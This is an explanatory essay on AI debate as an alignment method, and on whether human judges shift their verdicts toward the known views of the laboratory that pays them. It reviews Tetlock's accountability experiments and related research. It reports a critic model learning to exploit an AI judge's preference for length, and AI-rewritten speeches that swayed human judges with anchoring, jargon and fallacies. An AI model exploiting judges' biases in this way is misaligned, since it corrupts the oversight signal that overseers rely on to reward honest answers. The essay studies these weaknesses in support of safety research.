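# How judges in AI debates conform to the known views of those who evaluate them

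## Debate, its human judges and the people who evaluate them

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to give honest and useful answers. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, a judge picks the winner, and the judge's verdict can be used to train the systems. The method relies on the judge to weigh the arguments, but human judges usually work for a laboratory or research team that checks their work, pays them and decides whether to keep them. People who must justify a judgment to an audience whose views they know tend to move toward those views, a habit that the psychologist Philip Tetlock named the acceptability heuristic. If judges of AI debates share this habit, their verdicts partly reflect the laboratory's own opinions. The error would be hardest to notice in debates about what is right or acceptable, because there is no answer key to check the verdicts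 against.

### From a question to a reward

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. In its simplest version, two AI systems see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human reads the exchange and decides who won. The human may be told, for example, to favour the debater who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum (one debater's win is the other's loss), and training pushes each to raise its own chance of winning.

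Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge did not need to think of passports, because each debater had a motive to raise whatever the other left out. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

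They also give a mathematical analogy for why arguing could extend a judge's reach. The judge is a procedure, H, that reads a statement and returns 1 for true or 0 for false. A judge working alone on a question q computes H(q). If one system, Alice, may offer supporting evidence x, the answer is yes whenever some x exists with H(q, x) = 1. If an opponent, Bob, may reply, Alice wins only if she can find an x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every reply y from Bob. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every" to the condition. Even if H is limited to what a computer can do in a reasonable (polynomial) time, perfect play over polynomially many rounds settles every question in the class PSPACE. That class covers whatever a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and computer scientists believe it is far larger than what H could settle alone.

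However, each of these formulas contains the judge H. More rounds let a limited judge handle harder questions, but they offer no guarantee if H returns 1 for a reason unrelated to the question, such as that an employer likes the answer.

The last step turns verdicts into rewards. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggested training a second model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. If the human verdicts had a consistent bias, the predictor would learn it and apply it to debates that no human reads.

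Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind have since run this step at scale with an AI judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), they trained one language model as both a solver of mathematics problems and a critic who attacks the solutions. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times, and each role's reward was its share of the votes, so six votes for the solver gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge's decisions stayed in line with the correct answers for much longer than in training without a critic, and the solver's best accuracy was about 2 percentage points higher.

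In the same project, the critic readily learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem. Debaters could exploit a human judge's lean toward an employer's opinion in a similar way, though this is an extrapolation, since the judge in these experiments was a machine.

### Why the proposers wanted human judges

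The original reason for involving people, even if a machine can judge, was that human values are too complex to write down as rules, as Irving and Askell (2019) argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. People often cannot give the reasons behind their moral intuitions, but they can say whether one outcome is better than another in a particular case. A developer could therefore ask people many such questions and train a system on the answers. On this view, a system can learn how the world works from books and websites, but it needs human judgments to separate the good patterns from the bad ones.

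People's quick answers to direct questions are unreliable because people have biases, lack expert knowledge and run out of time. Irving and Askell wanted answers closer to what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, which they describe as the answer a person would give without those limits. They proposed debate as a way to approximate it, since the judge answers only after hearing the reasons on each side.

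They did not assume that people would be good at this. They pictured debate as an amplifier. A judge willing to give up a bias once somebody exposes it could end up giving unbiased verdicts, but one who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed could end up worse than before. The 2018 paper had already conceded that someone could trust debate to tell a cat from a dog in a hidden picture and still doubt it for complex moral questions. It had also asked whether arguments can move people away from mistaken moral sentiments.

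*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), still lists good human input as one of the conditions on which the method depends. The institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* includes prior beliefs, limited attention, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic human error.

All the faults on that list come from the judge. The job itself can add another source of error, which could affect even a judge who has none of those faults.

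### To whom a judge answers

Accountability here means expecting to have to justify one's judgment to someone else. The evaluator is whoever checks, pays, keeps or dismisses the judge. Psychologists who study accountability in experiments call the evaluator the audience.

Human judges in debate research are already evaluated by the people who recruit them. Two studies from 2026 found their judges through Prolific, a website where researchers hire paid participants and then approve or reject their submissions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) required a 95% approval rate on past work, and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) required 100%. Under a 100% requirement, a single rejection by any researcher can exclude a participant from later studies.

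An approval rate makes judges only weakly accountable. They risk a bad mark but do not have to give reasons, and the mark need not depend on anybody's opinion. Liu and colleagues, for instance, excluded 31 of their 400 submissions from the analysis because the participants had failed a check on the story or read implausibly fast, not because of how they had voted.

Judging as a regular job would probably involve much closer supervision. Irving and Askell imagined that training an advanced system might take thousands or tens of thousands of people. They suggested finding the good judges by comparing each person's verdicts with those of other judges, people given more time, or recognised experts. They also considered removing people who supply poor data, having peers assess one another's reasoning, and giving better judges more weight or a supervisory role. These are sensible ways to run a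 large workforce, but they would also make judges aware that they may be asked to explain any verdict.

### Debates with an answer key

When a debate concerns a fact, the evaluator can check the judge against the truth. Carro and colleagues did this with 507 participants, using claims about little-known scientific and technical developments. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among judges who read a debate on the claim they were judging and then decided alone. Accuracy did not improve among judges who instead questioned a single AI adviser arguing for one answer. People can evidently learn something from a debate, though they still make many mistakes.

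An answer key also lets the evaluator pay judges for accuracy, as Liu and colleagues did. Each participant read one debate about a detective story, in which one language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Participants earned $4.50, plus $0.50 for picking the right side. A judge paid this way has little reason to wonder whom the researchers suspect, because the bonus depends on the story's solution.

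The researchers prepared 68 debates from four stories. Each story had one plain version, and in the other 64 debates a model rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a weakness in human judgment. Some rewritten speeches used anchoring, presenting a piece of information early to influence how judges interpreted what followed. Others added length, fallacious reasoning or professional-sounding jargon. The model rewrote the truthful side's arguments in half of these debates and the untruthful side's in the other half, so the researchers could separate the effect of the rhetoric from that of the truth.

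Among the 369 participants who remained after exclusions, verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) toward the side whose speeches carried the manipulation. This is half the full effect, since a side was about 17 points more likely to win when its own speeches carried the manipulation than when its opponent's did.

The finding is statistically significant only for the four manipulations taken together. Each one alone produced a shift of 7.1 to 11.1 points in the expected direction, but none of these shifts was significant. The researchers had also screened the debates with six language models before any human saw them. They kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one model toward the manipulated side and moved none away. The 8.6-point shift therefore comes from debates selected for their power to sway a judge, and debaters might rarely produce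 such speeches on their own.

Another limit is that the researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged from the plain version. The opponent therefore never answered the manipulated text, even though debate is supposed to make opponents answer each other. A reply might have helped, since the 88 participants who correctly identified the side using the tactic chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

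Liu and colleagues did not test accountability either. No group of judges learned an evaluator's opinion, and the study did not vary whom the judges answered to. But an irrelevant influence affected the verdicts even though judges could earn a cash bonus for getting the truth right, so there is no reason to assume that judges without a bonus will ignore other irrelevant influences.

The influence of an evaluator's opinion may also be harder to remove than that of jargon or padding. A judge who notices a rhetorical trick can discount it without losing anything. But if a debater warns the judge, "You favour this answer because your employer does," the judge may agree entirely and still have the same reason to please the employer.

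### When there is no answer key

A value question asks what is right, better or acceptable, and has no agreed correct answer. Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics because they could check the answers, but they name "navigating subjective value judgments and tradeoffs" among the tasks where methods like debate are most needed. Irving and Askell noted that if an independent source of truth existed, developers would train on it directly, and that without one they cannot measure whether a debate reached the correct answer. The UK AISI agenda avoids this problem by assuming that outputs have a quality that is knowable in theory, even if nobody can see it immediately, but that assumption is itself disputed for many value questions.

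Questions of fact and value overlap. Whether a drug is worth taking depends partly on what it does, and a judge can be plainly wrong about that part. Some value questions also allow a partial check. In Irving and Askell's résumé example, perhaps nobody knows whether the applicant deserves an interview, but most people agree that the answer should not depend on whether the name sounds white or African American. An evaluator could catch a judge whose answer changes with the name. This test cannot settle how generous the judge should be to applicants in general, so a strict judge and a lenient one may both pass.

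Without an answer key, the evaluator must still decide whose verdicts are good. It can compare them with its own opinion, with guidelines its staff wrote, or with the verdicts of other judges. The first two openly reflect the evaluator's view, and the third also reflects it whenever the other judges have already absorbed it. The evaluator's opinion therefore tends to replace the answer key, even in a laboratory that never set out to impose its opinion. A judge who wants to keep the work then has a practical reason to consider what the evaluator thinks. How strongly real judges respond to that reason is an empirical question that studies of factual debates cannot answer.

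### The expedition debate

Suppose a debate asks whether an AI assistant should help a competent adult plan a lawful but dangerous solo expedition. One debater argues for helping because the adult understands the risk and a better plan makes the trip safer. The other argues for refusing because the plan might persuade a hesitant person to go, and rescuers may have to share the danger. The judge answers on a scale from 1 (refuse) to 7 (help). The debater who argued for helping wins if the answer is above 4, and the opponent wins if it is below 4. After reading the arguments, the judge concludes that the answer should be 3, but the laboratory's known view is 6.

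No answer key shows that the 3 is right or the 6 is wrong, and the laboratory may well have thought about the question longer than the judge has. If the laboratory only wanted its policy applied, it could say so and skip the debate. But if it wants to learn what a person concludes after hearing both sides, a judge who privately rates the case a 3 and records a 5 spoils the result. The reward goes to the debater the judge thinks should have lost, and the laboratory counts the verdict as support for its view even though that view produced the verdict.

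The 6 can reach the judge by three routes:

- **Beliefs about the researchers.** The judge may infer what they hope to hear from their publications, from the wording of the task or from a remark during training.
- **Annotator guidelines.** The laboratory's written instructions for rating may contain its view, perhaps as a worked example in which a mountaineer gets full help.
- **Majority verdicts.** The laboratory may pay or retain judges according to how often they match the others. If most of the others record a 6, an honest 3 costs the judge money, even if nobody at the laboratory has ever stated an opinion about expeditions.

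## What accountable people do when they know their audience's views

A judge who learns that the laboratory would rate the expedition a 6 may still record a 3. Psychologists have studied for decades how often people in this position yield to their audience, mostly by asking them about politics. Tetlock's experiments from the 1980s are the most useful here because he measured both how far people shifted their stated views toward their audience's and how carefully they thought about the issue.

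### The social contingency model

In a 1985 essay, Tetlock objected that laboratory research on judgment had largely ignored the social setting in which people make decisions. Outside the laboratory, people usually have to explain their decisions to somebody. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of the essay, he proposed thinking of the decision-maker as a politician who wants to keep the approval and respect of the people they answer to.

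Tetlock also assumed that people save mental effort. Psychologists call someone a "cognitive miser" if they rely on shortcuts that give a quick and confident answer. If both assumptions hold, an accountable person will try to stay in the audience's favour with as little thought as possible. How they do this depends on the situation, and Tetlock called his theory the social contingency model.

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) argued that how people cope with accountability depends on whether they know the audience's views and whether they have already committed themselves to a position.

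Someone who knows the audience's views and has not committed to a position can use the acceptability heuristic, taking a position the audience is likely to accept without doing the work of weighing the arguments. Researchers can measure this as a strategic attitude shift, in which the person's stated opinion moves toward the audience's known view.

People who do not know their audience's views cannot copy them. Objections could come from any side, so they try to anticipate them and prepare for them. Tetlock called this preemptive self-criticism.

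Once people have committed themselves to a position, both of these responses become less appealing, because changing their minds can look like a lack of conviction. They then put most of their effort into defensive bolstering, which means collecting reasons for the position they already hold. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock described bolstering as almost the opposite of preemptive self-criticism and said it makes people more extreme and more rigid. It may be worst among people who fear for their jobs. Tetlock and colleagues cite an experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers put the most additional resources into a failing policy when they had little job security and answered to a sceptical board.

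On this model, a judge in the expedition debate who knows about the laboratory's 6 and has not yet decided would record something close to 6 without much thought. A judge who did not know the laboratory's view would try to imagine what a cautious reviewer and a permissive one might each say about the answer. A judge who had already submitted a 3 and then had to explain it would look for more reasons why 3 was right.

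The model was attractive partly because it could explain findings that seemed to conflict. Accountability made people conform in some studies, made them less prone to well-known errors of judgment in others, and made them stubborn in still others. Tetlock argued that the results differed because the researchers had put people in different situations. His account allowed for mixed responses. People facing an unknown audience might guess its opinion and move toward the guess while also preparing for objections, and people facing a known audience might come to accept its reasoning as their own.

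In the 1985 essay, Tetlock also thought that researchers should look into multiple advocacy, a proposal by Alexander George that is similar to AI debate. People from different parts of an organisation would hold a structured, balanced debate, and George considered it crucial that they not know the top leaders' views.

### Liberal, conservative and unknown audiences in 1983

Tetlock had already tested part of the model in an experiment published in 1983. Some participants expected to justify their political opinions to a liberal, some to a conservative and some to a person whose views they did not know. Those expecting a liberal gave more liberal opinions than people who had not been told they would have to justify theirs, and those expecting a conservative gave more conservative ones. Expecting an audience with known views did not affect the complexity of participants' thinking, but those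 who did not know their audience's views thought in more complex ways and seemed to anticipate counterarguments.

Accounts differ slightly on whether people shifted their opinions when they did not know their audience's views. Psych Safety reports no shift. Kunka (1985), in *Sociopolitical Orientation and Self-Presentation in the Measurement of Moral Judgement*, a doctoral dissertation that borrowed Tetlock's method, reports a slight shift in the liberal direction. Tetlock suspected that these participants were guessing, since they knew that the other person was a university student and might reasonably expect a student to be liberal. Similarly, a judge in an AI debate who has not been told the laboratory's view can still guess at it.

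Kunka also pointed out that Tetlock had not measured what the participants believed beforehand, so a shift toward the audience could have been conformity or moderation. Earlier experiments had found that people who expect to discuss an issue often move toward the middle of the scale, perhaps because a middle position is easy to defend and makes a person look open-minded. For a liberal who expects to meet a conservative, conforming and moderating both mean moving to the right. The two can be distinguished when the audience is on the person's own side but more extreme, because conforming then means moving toward the extreme and moderating means moving toward the middle. In the earlier experiments, people in that position moved slightly toward the middle, and the researchers concluded that both pressures affected them.

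The distinction would affect who wins a debate. If a judge privately favours a 3 and knows about the laboratory's 6, either pressure will raise the number the judge records. But a judge who only wants to look moderate has no reason to go above the midpoint of 4, and the debater who argued for refusing still wins with any score below it. A conforming judge may go above 4, in which case the other debater wins.

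### The design of the 1989 experiment

Tetlock and colleagues set out to test all three responses in one experiment. They randomly assigned 325 subjects to eight groups, so each group had about 40 people. Every subject considered four controversial policies:

- affirmative action quotas, which reserve a percentage of university places or jobs for people from designated minorities
- tuition at the University of California, which at the time charged students only for services such as sports facilities and health care, and not for teaching
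- a nuclear freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop making and deploying new nuclear weapons
- capital punishment for particularly brutal crimes

Subjects in the unaccountable condition were promised anonymity. They marked their pages with a five-digit number they chose, and the experimenter said that researchers at another institution would analyse the answers. The experimenter asked them to be candid, because the project depended on knowing what people think when they don't have to worry about how others will react.

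The other subjects received the same promise about their written thoughts, but they also learned that they would later have to justify their opinions to another subject in a tape-recorded discussion. In the unknown-audience condition, they heard nothing about this person's politics. In the liberal condition, they learned that the person supported affirmative action and the nuclear freeze and opposed capital punishment and tuition. In the conservative condition, the person took the opposite position on all four issues. To make the accountability feel real, the researchers had these subjects sign their names and told them that their partner would see their ratings.

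In half of the groups (thoughts-first), subjects had five minutes to list their thoughts and feelings before they rated the policies. In the other half (attitudes-first), they rated the policies and then listed their thoughts. All subjects knew before starting whether they would have to justify themselves, and to whom.

The ratings used three seven-point scales, from unfair to fair, foolish to wise and bad to good. The researchers averaged the three ratings into one score for each issue, with higher scores meaning a more liberal attitude.

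### How the researchers scored complexity

The researchers also scored each list of thoughts from 1 to 7 for integrative complexity, which combines differentiation and integration. Differentiation is the number of distinct considerations or perspectives the writer recognises. Integration is the extent to which the writer connects them, which requires distinguishing them first.

The paper illustrates its scores with subjects' answers about capital punishment, though nobody received a 7. One writer called it barbaric, appealed to the commandment against killing and could not understand why anyone found the question difficult. That answer received a 1 because it treats a single consideration as decisive. Another writer wanted the ultimate penalty for the most disgusting crimes but worried about executing an innocent person. That answer received a 3 because it recognizes two considerations but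 doesn't connect them. A third compared victims' and criminals' points of view, then supported the death penalty only where guilt was certain and the crime especially vicious. That answer received a 5 because the writer reached those conditions by combining the two perspectives.

Two trained scorers read the texts, and their scores agreed well (a correlation of 0.87). When they disagreed, the researchers used the score from the one who knew neither the hypotheses nor which group a text came from.

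The score does not depend on which side a person takes. People can argue for or against capital punishment in simple or complex ways. A high score also does not mean that the person is right. Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, asked people to predict how others had answered a personality test. Those who knew in advance that they would have to justify their predictions thought in more complex ways and predicted more accurately.

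In another task, however, the same habit of mind made predictions worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, had undergraduates predict a student's grades from the number of hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. Some undergraduates also read irrelevant details, such as how often he played tennis. Such details generally make people's predictions less extreme, an error known as the dilution effect, and accountable people made this error more than others did. They used more of the information they were given but were no better at telling which parts were useful. An AI debater could exploit this by adding irrelevant details, so considering everything does not necessarily help a judge decide well.

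### How far the opinions moved

The averages across the four issues were as follows:

| Order | Audience | Liberalism (1 to 7) | Complexity (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts first | None (unaccountable) | 4.80 | 1.56 |
| Thoughts first | Unknown | 4.68 | 2.05 |
| Thoughts first | Liberal | 5.49 | 1.66 |
| Thoughts first | Conservative | 4.37 | 1.76 |
| Attitudes first | None (unaccountable) | 4.64 | 1.64 |
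| Attitudes first | Unknown | 4.50 | 1.39 |
| Attitudes first | Liberal | 4.71 | 1.32 |
| Attitudes first | Conservative | 4.67 | 1.47 |

Among people who listed their thoughts first, those expecting a liberal audience averaged 0.69 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7 than those with no audience, and those expecting a conservative audience averaged 0.43 points lower. Both differences are statistically significant. The gap between the groups expecting a liberal and a conservative was 1.12 points. Since the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the expected audience is the obvious explanation for these differences.

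Moderation alone does not explain this pattern well. Participants who were not accountable averaged 4.80, already on the liberal side of the midpoint, and those accountable to a liberal audience averaged higher still. A general drift toward the middle would have lowered the average. But this experiment did not record individual starting positions either, so part of the rise could have come from conservatives moving to the centre while liberals stayed where they were.

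An unknown audience made little difference to the opinions, with the average falling by 0.12 to 4.68. The researchers had worried that people in this condition might avoid thinking by choosing the safe middle of the scale, but an average that far above the midpoint of 4 gives little sign that they did.

The thoughts people listed shifted in the same direction as their ratings, even though the experimenter had promised to keep the lists confidential. People expecting a liberal wrote an average of 2.00 liberal thoughts and 0.49 conservative ones per issue. Those expecting a conservative wrote 1.49 liberal thoughts and 0.93 conservative ones. Adjusting statistically for these thoughts reduced the audience's effect on the ratings but did not eliminate it.

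### How carefully people thought

The most complex thinking in the experiment came from people who listed their thoughts first and didn't know their audience's views. Their complexity scores averaged 2.05, significantly higher than the averages for people with a liberal audience (1.66), a conservative audience (1.76) or no audience (1.56).

People who knew their audience's views thought less complexly than people who didn't know them, but no less complexly than people who answered to nobody. They averaged slightly higher than this last group, but the paper reports no direct test of the difference, so it may be due to chance. The safest reading is that having to answer to an audience improved people's thinking only when they didn't know its views.

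A laboratory could therefore find it hard to spot conformity in judges' written reasons. If it compared reasons from judges who knew its views with reasons from anonymous judges who did not have to justify themselves, and the results followed the pattern of this experiment, the two sets would look about equally thoughtful. Yet the first group's ratings would have moved about half a point toward the laboratory's views.

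Having an unknown audience also improved scores only modestly in absolute terms. A score of 2 falls between presenting one side of an issue and recognising two, so even the most self-critical group wrote fairly simple texts on average. The gain was significant on three of the four issues, and the difference was in the same direction on the fourth, tuition.

The researchers also calculated how consistently each person's thoughts favoured one side, on an index where 1 means that every thought pointed the same way. The average was 0.82 with a liberal audience, 0.74 with a conservative one and 0.75 with an unknown one, so people expecting a conservative wrote down about as mixed a set of thoughts as people who did not know what to expect. Most subjects were liberal, and they often listed conservative thoughts as qualifications to a liberal line of reasoning. People may think a little more when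 they face somebody who disagrees with most of their own circle than when they face somebody who shares its views.

### When people committed themselves first

The audience had no significant effect on opinions when people gave their ratings before listing their thoughts. Those expecting a liberal averaged 4.71, and those expecting a conservative averaged 4.67. Tetlock and colleagues had predicted a shift whichever came first, since people should be able to use a mental shortcut without five minutes of preparation. The shift appeared only after people had time to think, which suggests that conforming took some thought.

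The shift appeared in the thoughts-first condition, which is probably the closer match to judging an AI debate, because judges read an exchange of arguments before they record a verdict. The match is imperfect, though, because the subjects spent their five minutes producing their own thoughts, while a judge spends much of the time following someone else's.

The attitudes-first groups also provided the evidence for defensive bolstering. With an unknown audience, the complexity score was 1.39 when people had already given their ratings and 2.05 when they had not. The prospect of questions from a stranger encouraged self-criticism in people who were still free to choose a position, but self-defence in people who had already chosen one.

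Commitment alone did not simplify people's thinking. Unaccountable people scored 1.64 for complexity after giving their ratings and 1.56 before, which is no real difference. Thoughts became simpler and more one-sided only when people also expected to justify themselves, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected even private commitment to have this effect. Among people who gave their attitudes first, thinking was less complex with each of the three kinds of audience than with no audience, although the difference was only marginal for a conservative audience.

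A judge who writes an explanation after submitting a verdict may therefore defend the verdict instead of explaining how they reached it. A laboratory that reads such explanations to check for careful judgment would be reading the kind of text that scored lowest in this experiment.

### Who shifted, and how they felt

Accountable subjects were more nervous than unaccountable ones (4.30 against 3.11 on a seven-point scale) and less comfortable with the experiment, but they also liked it more and had more fun. The prospect of a taped conversation evidently mattered to them, even though the conversation had no further consequences.

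Tetlock and colleagues expected socially anxious people to shift more, since they worry about how others see them, but found almost no relation between social anxiety and shifting. Dogmatic people wrote less complex thoughts in general, but dogmatism did not predict who would defend a position and who would criticise it. The researchers thought a study designed around personality might find more. On this evidence, a laboratory could not use a social anxiety questionnaire to screen out judges who are likely to conform.

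### From political opinions to debate verdicts

The largely liberal subject pool makes the sizes of the two shifts difficult to compare. Tetlock and colleagues thought the prevailing mood probably made people less willing to move to the right, so the 0.43-point shift toward a conservative audience may be smaller than it would have been elsewhere. The shift toward a liberal audience was larger, but people who moved that way were approaching both their discussion partner's view and the majority opinion around them, and the experiment cannot separate the two influences. The conservative condition is clearer evidence for the effect of an audience, because people there moved toward their partner's view and away from the majority's.

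The subjects were also stating attitudes to familiar policies, and many must have had an opinion on capital punishment before they arrived. They did not hear two sides of a case and judge who had argued better. A judge in an AI debate often faces a narrower question for the first time and reads strong arguments for both answers. Reading both sides might make the judge less dependent on the evaluator's opinion, but it might also give the judge a respectable reason to choose whichever answer the evaluator prefers.

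Earlier research gives mixed guidance on whether people shift toward an audience's views or resist them. In Kunka's review, people tend to shift when the topic has little personal importance for them, when they have had no chance to prepare and when they expect to gain from agreeing or lose from disagreeing. They tend to resist when the topic matters a great deal to them or when they have prepared. Many debate judges would have little personal stake in a question and something to gain by agreeing, which points to a shift. However, reading a debate is a form of preparation, which on this account should help them resist. In the 1989 experiment, by contrast, people shifted only when they had time to think first. Extrapolating from either result can't settle what debate judges will do.

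The audience in the experiment was another subject, whom people expected to meet for one conversation. This person could disagree with them but had no power over their pay or employment. A laboratory has that power over the judges it employs, so its known views might influence them more. But a judge who records hundreds of verdicts may never have to discuss most of them, and a remote employer may be easier to forget than a person one is about to meet. The experiment therefore does not show how far a paid judge would conform to the laboratory's views.

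It can still roughly show what a shift of this size would do. Suppose every judge of the expedition debate moved 0.69 points toward the laboratory's 6, matching the average shift toward a liberal audience. A judge who privately favoured a 3 would record about 3.7, and the debater arguing for refusal would still win, but a judge who privately favoured a 3.5 would record about 4.2, and the other debater would win. Such shifts would reverse only close verdicts, always in the laboratory's favour. However, 0.69 is an average, and it could also come from a minority of judges moving two or three points while the rest didn't move. Some clear verdicts would then change too.

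## Whether the shift changes minds or only stated opinions

Suppose two judges of the expedition debate each record a 5. The first privately settled on a 3 but wrote 5 because the laboratory favours a 6. The second read the whole debate while imagining how the laboratory would read it, and now believes that 5 is right. The laboratory sees the same number from both. A promise of anonymity might persuade the first judge to write 3, but it would not change the second judge's verdict.

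Psychologists knew about this problem long before Tetlock's experiments. Kelman (1953), in *Attitude Change as a Function of Response Restriction*, pointed out that some people outwardly conform to their group's norms without accepting them, and that researchers knew very little about how conformity related to real changes of attitude. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, organised their review of the research around four questions, including whether accountability alters how people think or merely what they say they think.

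### Three explanations

Tetlock called the effect the acceptability heuristic, which suggests an effortless shortcut, like saying "fine" when a colleague asks how you are. The person never works out an independent answer. Tetlock and colleagues described this kind of shift as overlearned and even automatic, so having five minutes to think should make no difference.

A deliberate misreport takes more work, because the judge has to reach a rating of, say, 3, consider who will read the verdict, and then write a 5. The judge still holds the original view, so it should reappear as soon as the judge has nothing to gain from hiding it.

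The shift could also be a real change of view. People who expect to explain themselves to a particular person may prepare by imagining how that person thinks. This makes that person's arguments easier to think of, so people draw on them when they ask themselves what they believe. Tetlock and colleagues predicted that this kind of shift would take time.

| Explanation | Meeting cancelled before the answer | Time to think before the answer | Anonymous answer |
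|---|---|---|---|
| Effortless shortcut | Little shift, unless the person has already settled on the audience's position | Same shift as without the time, or a smaller one | Little shift |
| Deliberate misreport | No shift | About the same shift | No shift |
| Real change of view | Shift remains | Larger shift | Shift remains if the person had already prepared for the audience |

The timing of a promise of anonymity affects whether people really change their views. Someone who knows from the start that nobody will ask for their reasons has no conversation to prepare for, and may never imagine the audience's perspective.

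### Time to think

In the 1989 experiment, people shifted only if they had listed their thoughts first, so Tetlock and colleagues doubted that the shift was always a heuristic. When they adjusted the ratings for the number of liberal and conservative thoughts each person had listed, the order of the tasks no longer significantly changed the audience's effect. They concluded that people had tried to understand their partner's politics and worked some of that perspective into their own view.

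This fits a real change of view better than a shortcut, but it doesn't rule out lying. Someone who plans to feign agreement with a conservative in a taped conversation also needs conservative arguments, and might use the five minutes to find some. The promise to keep the lists confidential makes this less likely, but people could still use the same thoughts in the conversation.

The part of the shift that remained after the adjustment was not necessarily misreported opinion either. The researchers only counted how many thoughts were liberal, conservative or neutral, so an argument that changed someone's mind had the same weight as a passing remark.

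Research on forewarning seems to point the other way. Wood and Quinn, in *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (2003), combined experiments in which researchers told people that they were about to hear a case against their own opinion, then measured the opinion before anyone had made the case. They expressed each result as an effect size, d:

d = (average opinion of warned people − average opinion of unwarned people) ÷ standard deviation of opinions

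A positive d means the warned people moved toward the expected speaker. Across 20 experiments, d averaged 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.46), so merely expecting the speech moved opinions by a little over a third of a standard deviation.

In four experiments, people listed their thoughts between the warning and the rating, and their average shift was practically zero (−0.02). In two experiments, one of which was also among those four, some people did an unrelated task instead, and they shifted by 0.60. Wood and Quinn concluded that people who agree in advance think very little about the issue, as the shortcut explanation predicts.

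These averages probably overstate the conflict with the 1989 experiment. Of the four thought-listing experiments, Wu's had more than three-quarters of the participants and found almost no shift (−0.07). In Mays's, people expected a highly persuasive message from an expert, and those who listed their thoughts shifted more than those who did not (1.17 against 0.61), though each group had only 16 people.

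People were also preparing for different things. People who expect a speech against their own opinion may spend the time thinking of replies, particularly if the outcome would affect them. Three experiments compared people with more and less at stake in an issue, for instance because a new university rule would take effect immediately or only years later. Those with more at stake moved away from the expected speaker's position (−0.31), while the others hardly moved (0.07).

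Tetlock's participants, by contrast, were preparing to explain themselves to someone, which gives people more reason to work out what that person would accept. A judge who must justify a verdict on the expedition without ever going on one seems closer to their situation. But the experiments also differed in their issues and audiences, so this is only a plausible way to reconcile the results.

### Calling off the meeting

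People who only pretend to agree with somebody they are about to meet should stop pretending when they learn that the meeting is off. Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested this in the 1970s. In Wood and Quinn's summary, participants shifted their opinions when they expected to face an opposing view, and returned to their original opinions once the researchers cancelled the meeting. Psychologists call such shifts elastic.

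Wood and Quinn found the same pattern on average in seven experiments that included a cancellation. The shift remaining after the cancellation was 0.08 (−0.09 to 0.25), significantly smaller than the 0.37 among people who still expected the message.

Results vary around the average. In two experiments by Hass and Mann, people expected to hear an expert argue about a factual matter. Their stated opinions shifted by 1.01 and 1.16 while they still expected the argument, and by 0.49 and 0.57 after it was cancelled, so about half of the shift seemed to remain. However, the groups were so small that the remaining shift could be due to chance.

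Pennington and Schlenker (1999), in *Accountability for consequential decisions*, found a shift that did persist after the expected meeting was canceled, in a setting much closer to a debate judge's. College students judged an invented cheating case, believing it was real and that they were deciding it for a student honor court. Those who expected to explain their decision face to face to a court official recommended harsher punishment than those who expected to meet the accused student or nobody. In a second experiment, students who expected to face the professor who had brought the charge were harsher than those who expected to face the accused. These differences appeared even when students wrote down their decisions after learning that the meeting had been canceled.

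Pennington and Schlenker inferred that the expected audience had affected how students viewed the case while deciding, not only what they were willing to report. This is the best direct evidence for a real change of view, but the cancellation may not have removed the audience entirely. Students thought the case was real, so they could still expect the court to read their recommendations. Anyone who wanted the official's approval therefore had some reason to stay harsh. Some students may also have chosen a punishment before they heard about the cancellation and not reconsidered it.

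The comparison in the second experiment also can't show whether expecting to face the professor made students harsher or expecting to face the accused made them more lenient. The first experiment is clearer, because students who expected to face the official were also harsher than students who expected no meeting.

Opinions may have shifted back in Cialdini's experiments because participants had an earlier opinion to return to. The students who considered the cheating case with the official in mind had no earlier opinion of it. Wood and Quinn found no sign that having a prior opinion affected how far people shifted, but whether it affects shifting back is a separate question. If this explanation is right, it's a problem for AI debate, because judges often first encounter the question in the debate.

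An elastic shift isn't necessarily a lie. McGuire and Millman proposed in 1965 that people protect their self-esteem by agreeing in advance with a speaker they expect to persuade them, which spares them from feeling gullible afterwards. *Self-esteem and consistency as determinants of anticipatory opinion change* describes two experiments, and the results of the second appear to favour this explanation. The motive would work even if nobody else learned the person's opinion, and it would disappear if the speech were cancelled. Cancelling a meeting can therefore separate lasting changes from temporary ones, but a temporary opinion may still be sincere.

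### Answering in private

People have no reason to misreport their opinions if nobody who matters will see their answers. Yet in most of the experiments in Wood and Quinn's collection, people expected only a private questionnaire, and the average shift in those 16 experiments was 0.40. In two experiments where people expected to discuss or defend their opinions, the average was −0.14, the opposite of what a desire to please would produce. Wood and Quinn add that being watched also made no significant difference in Asch's conformity experiments, where people judge the lengths of lines after hearing others give wrong answers.

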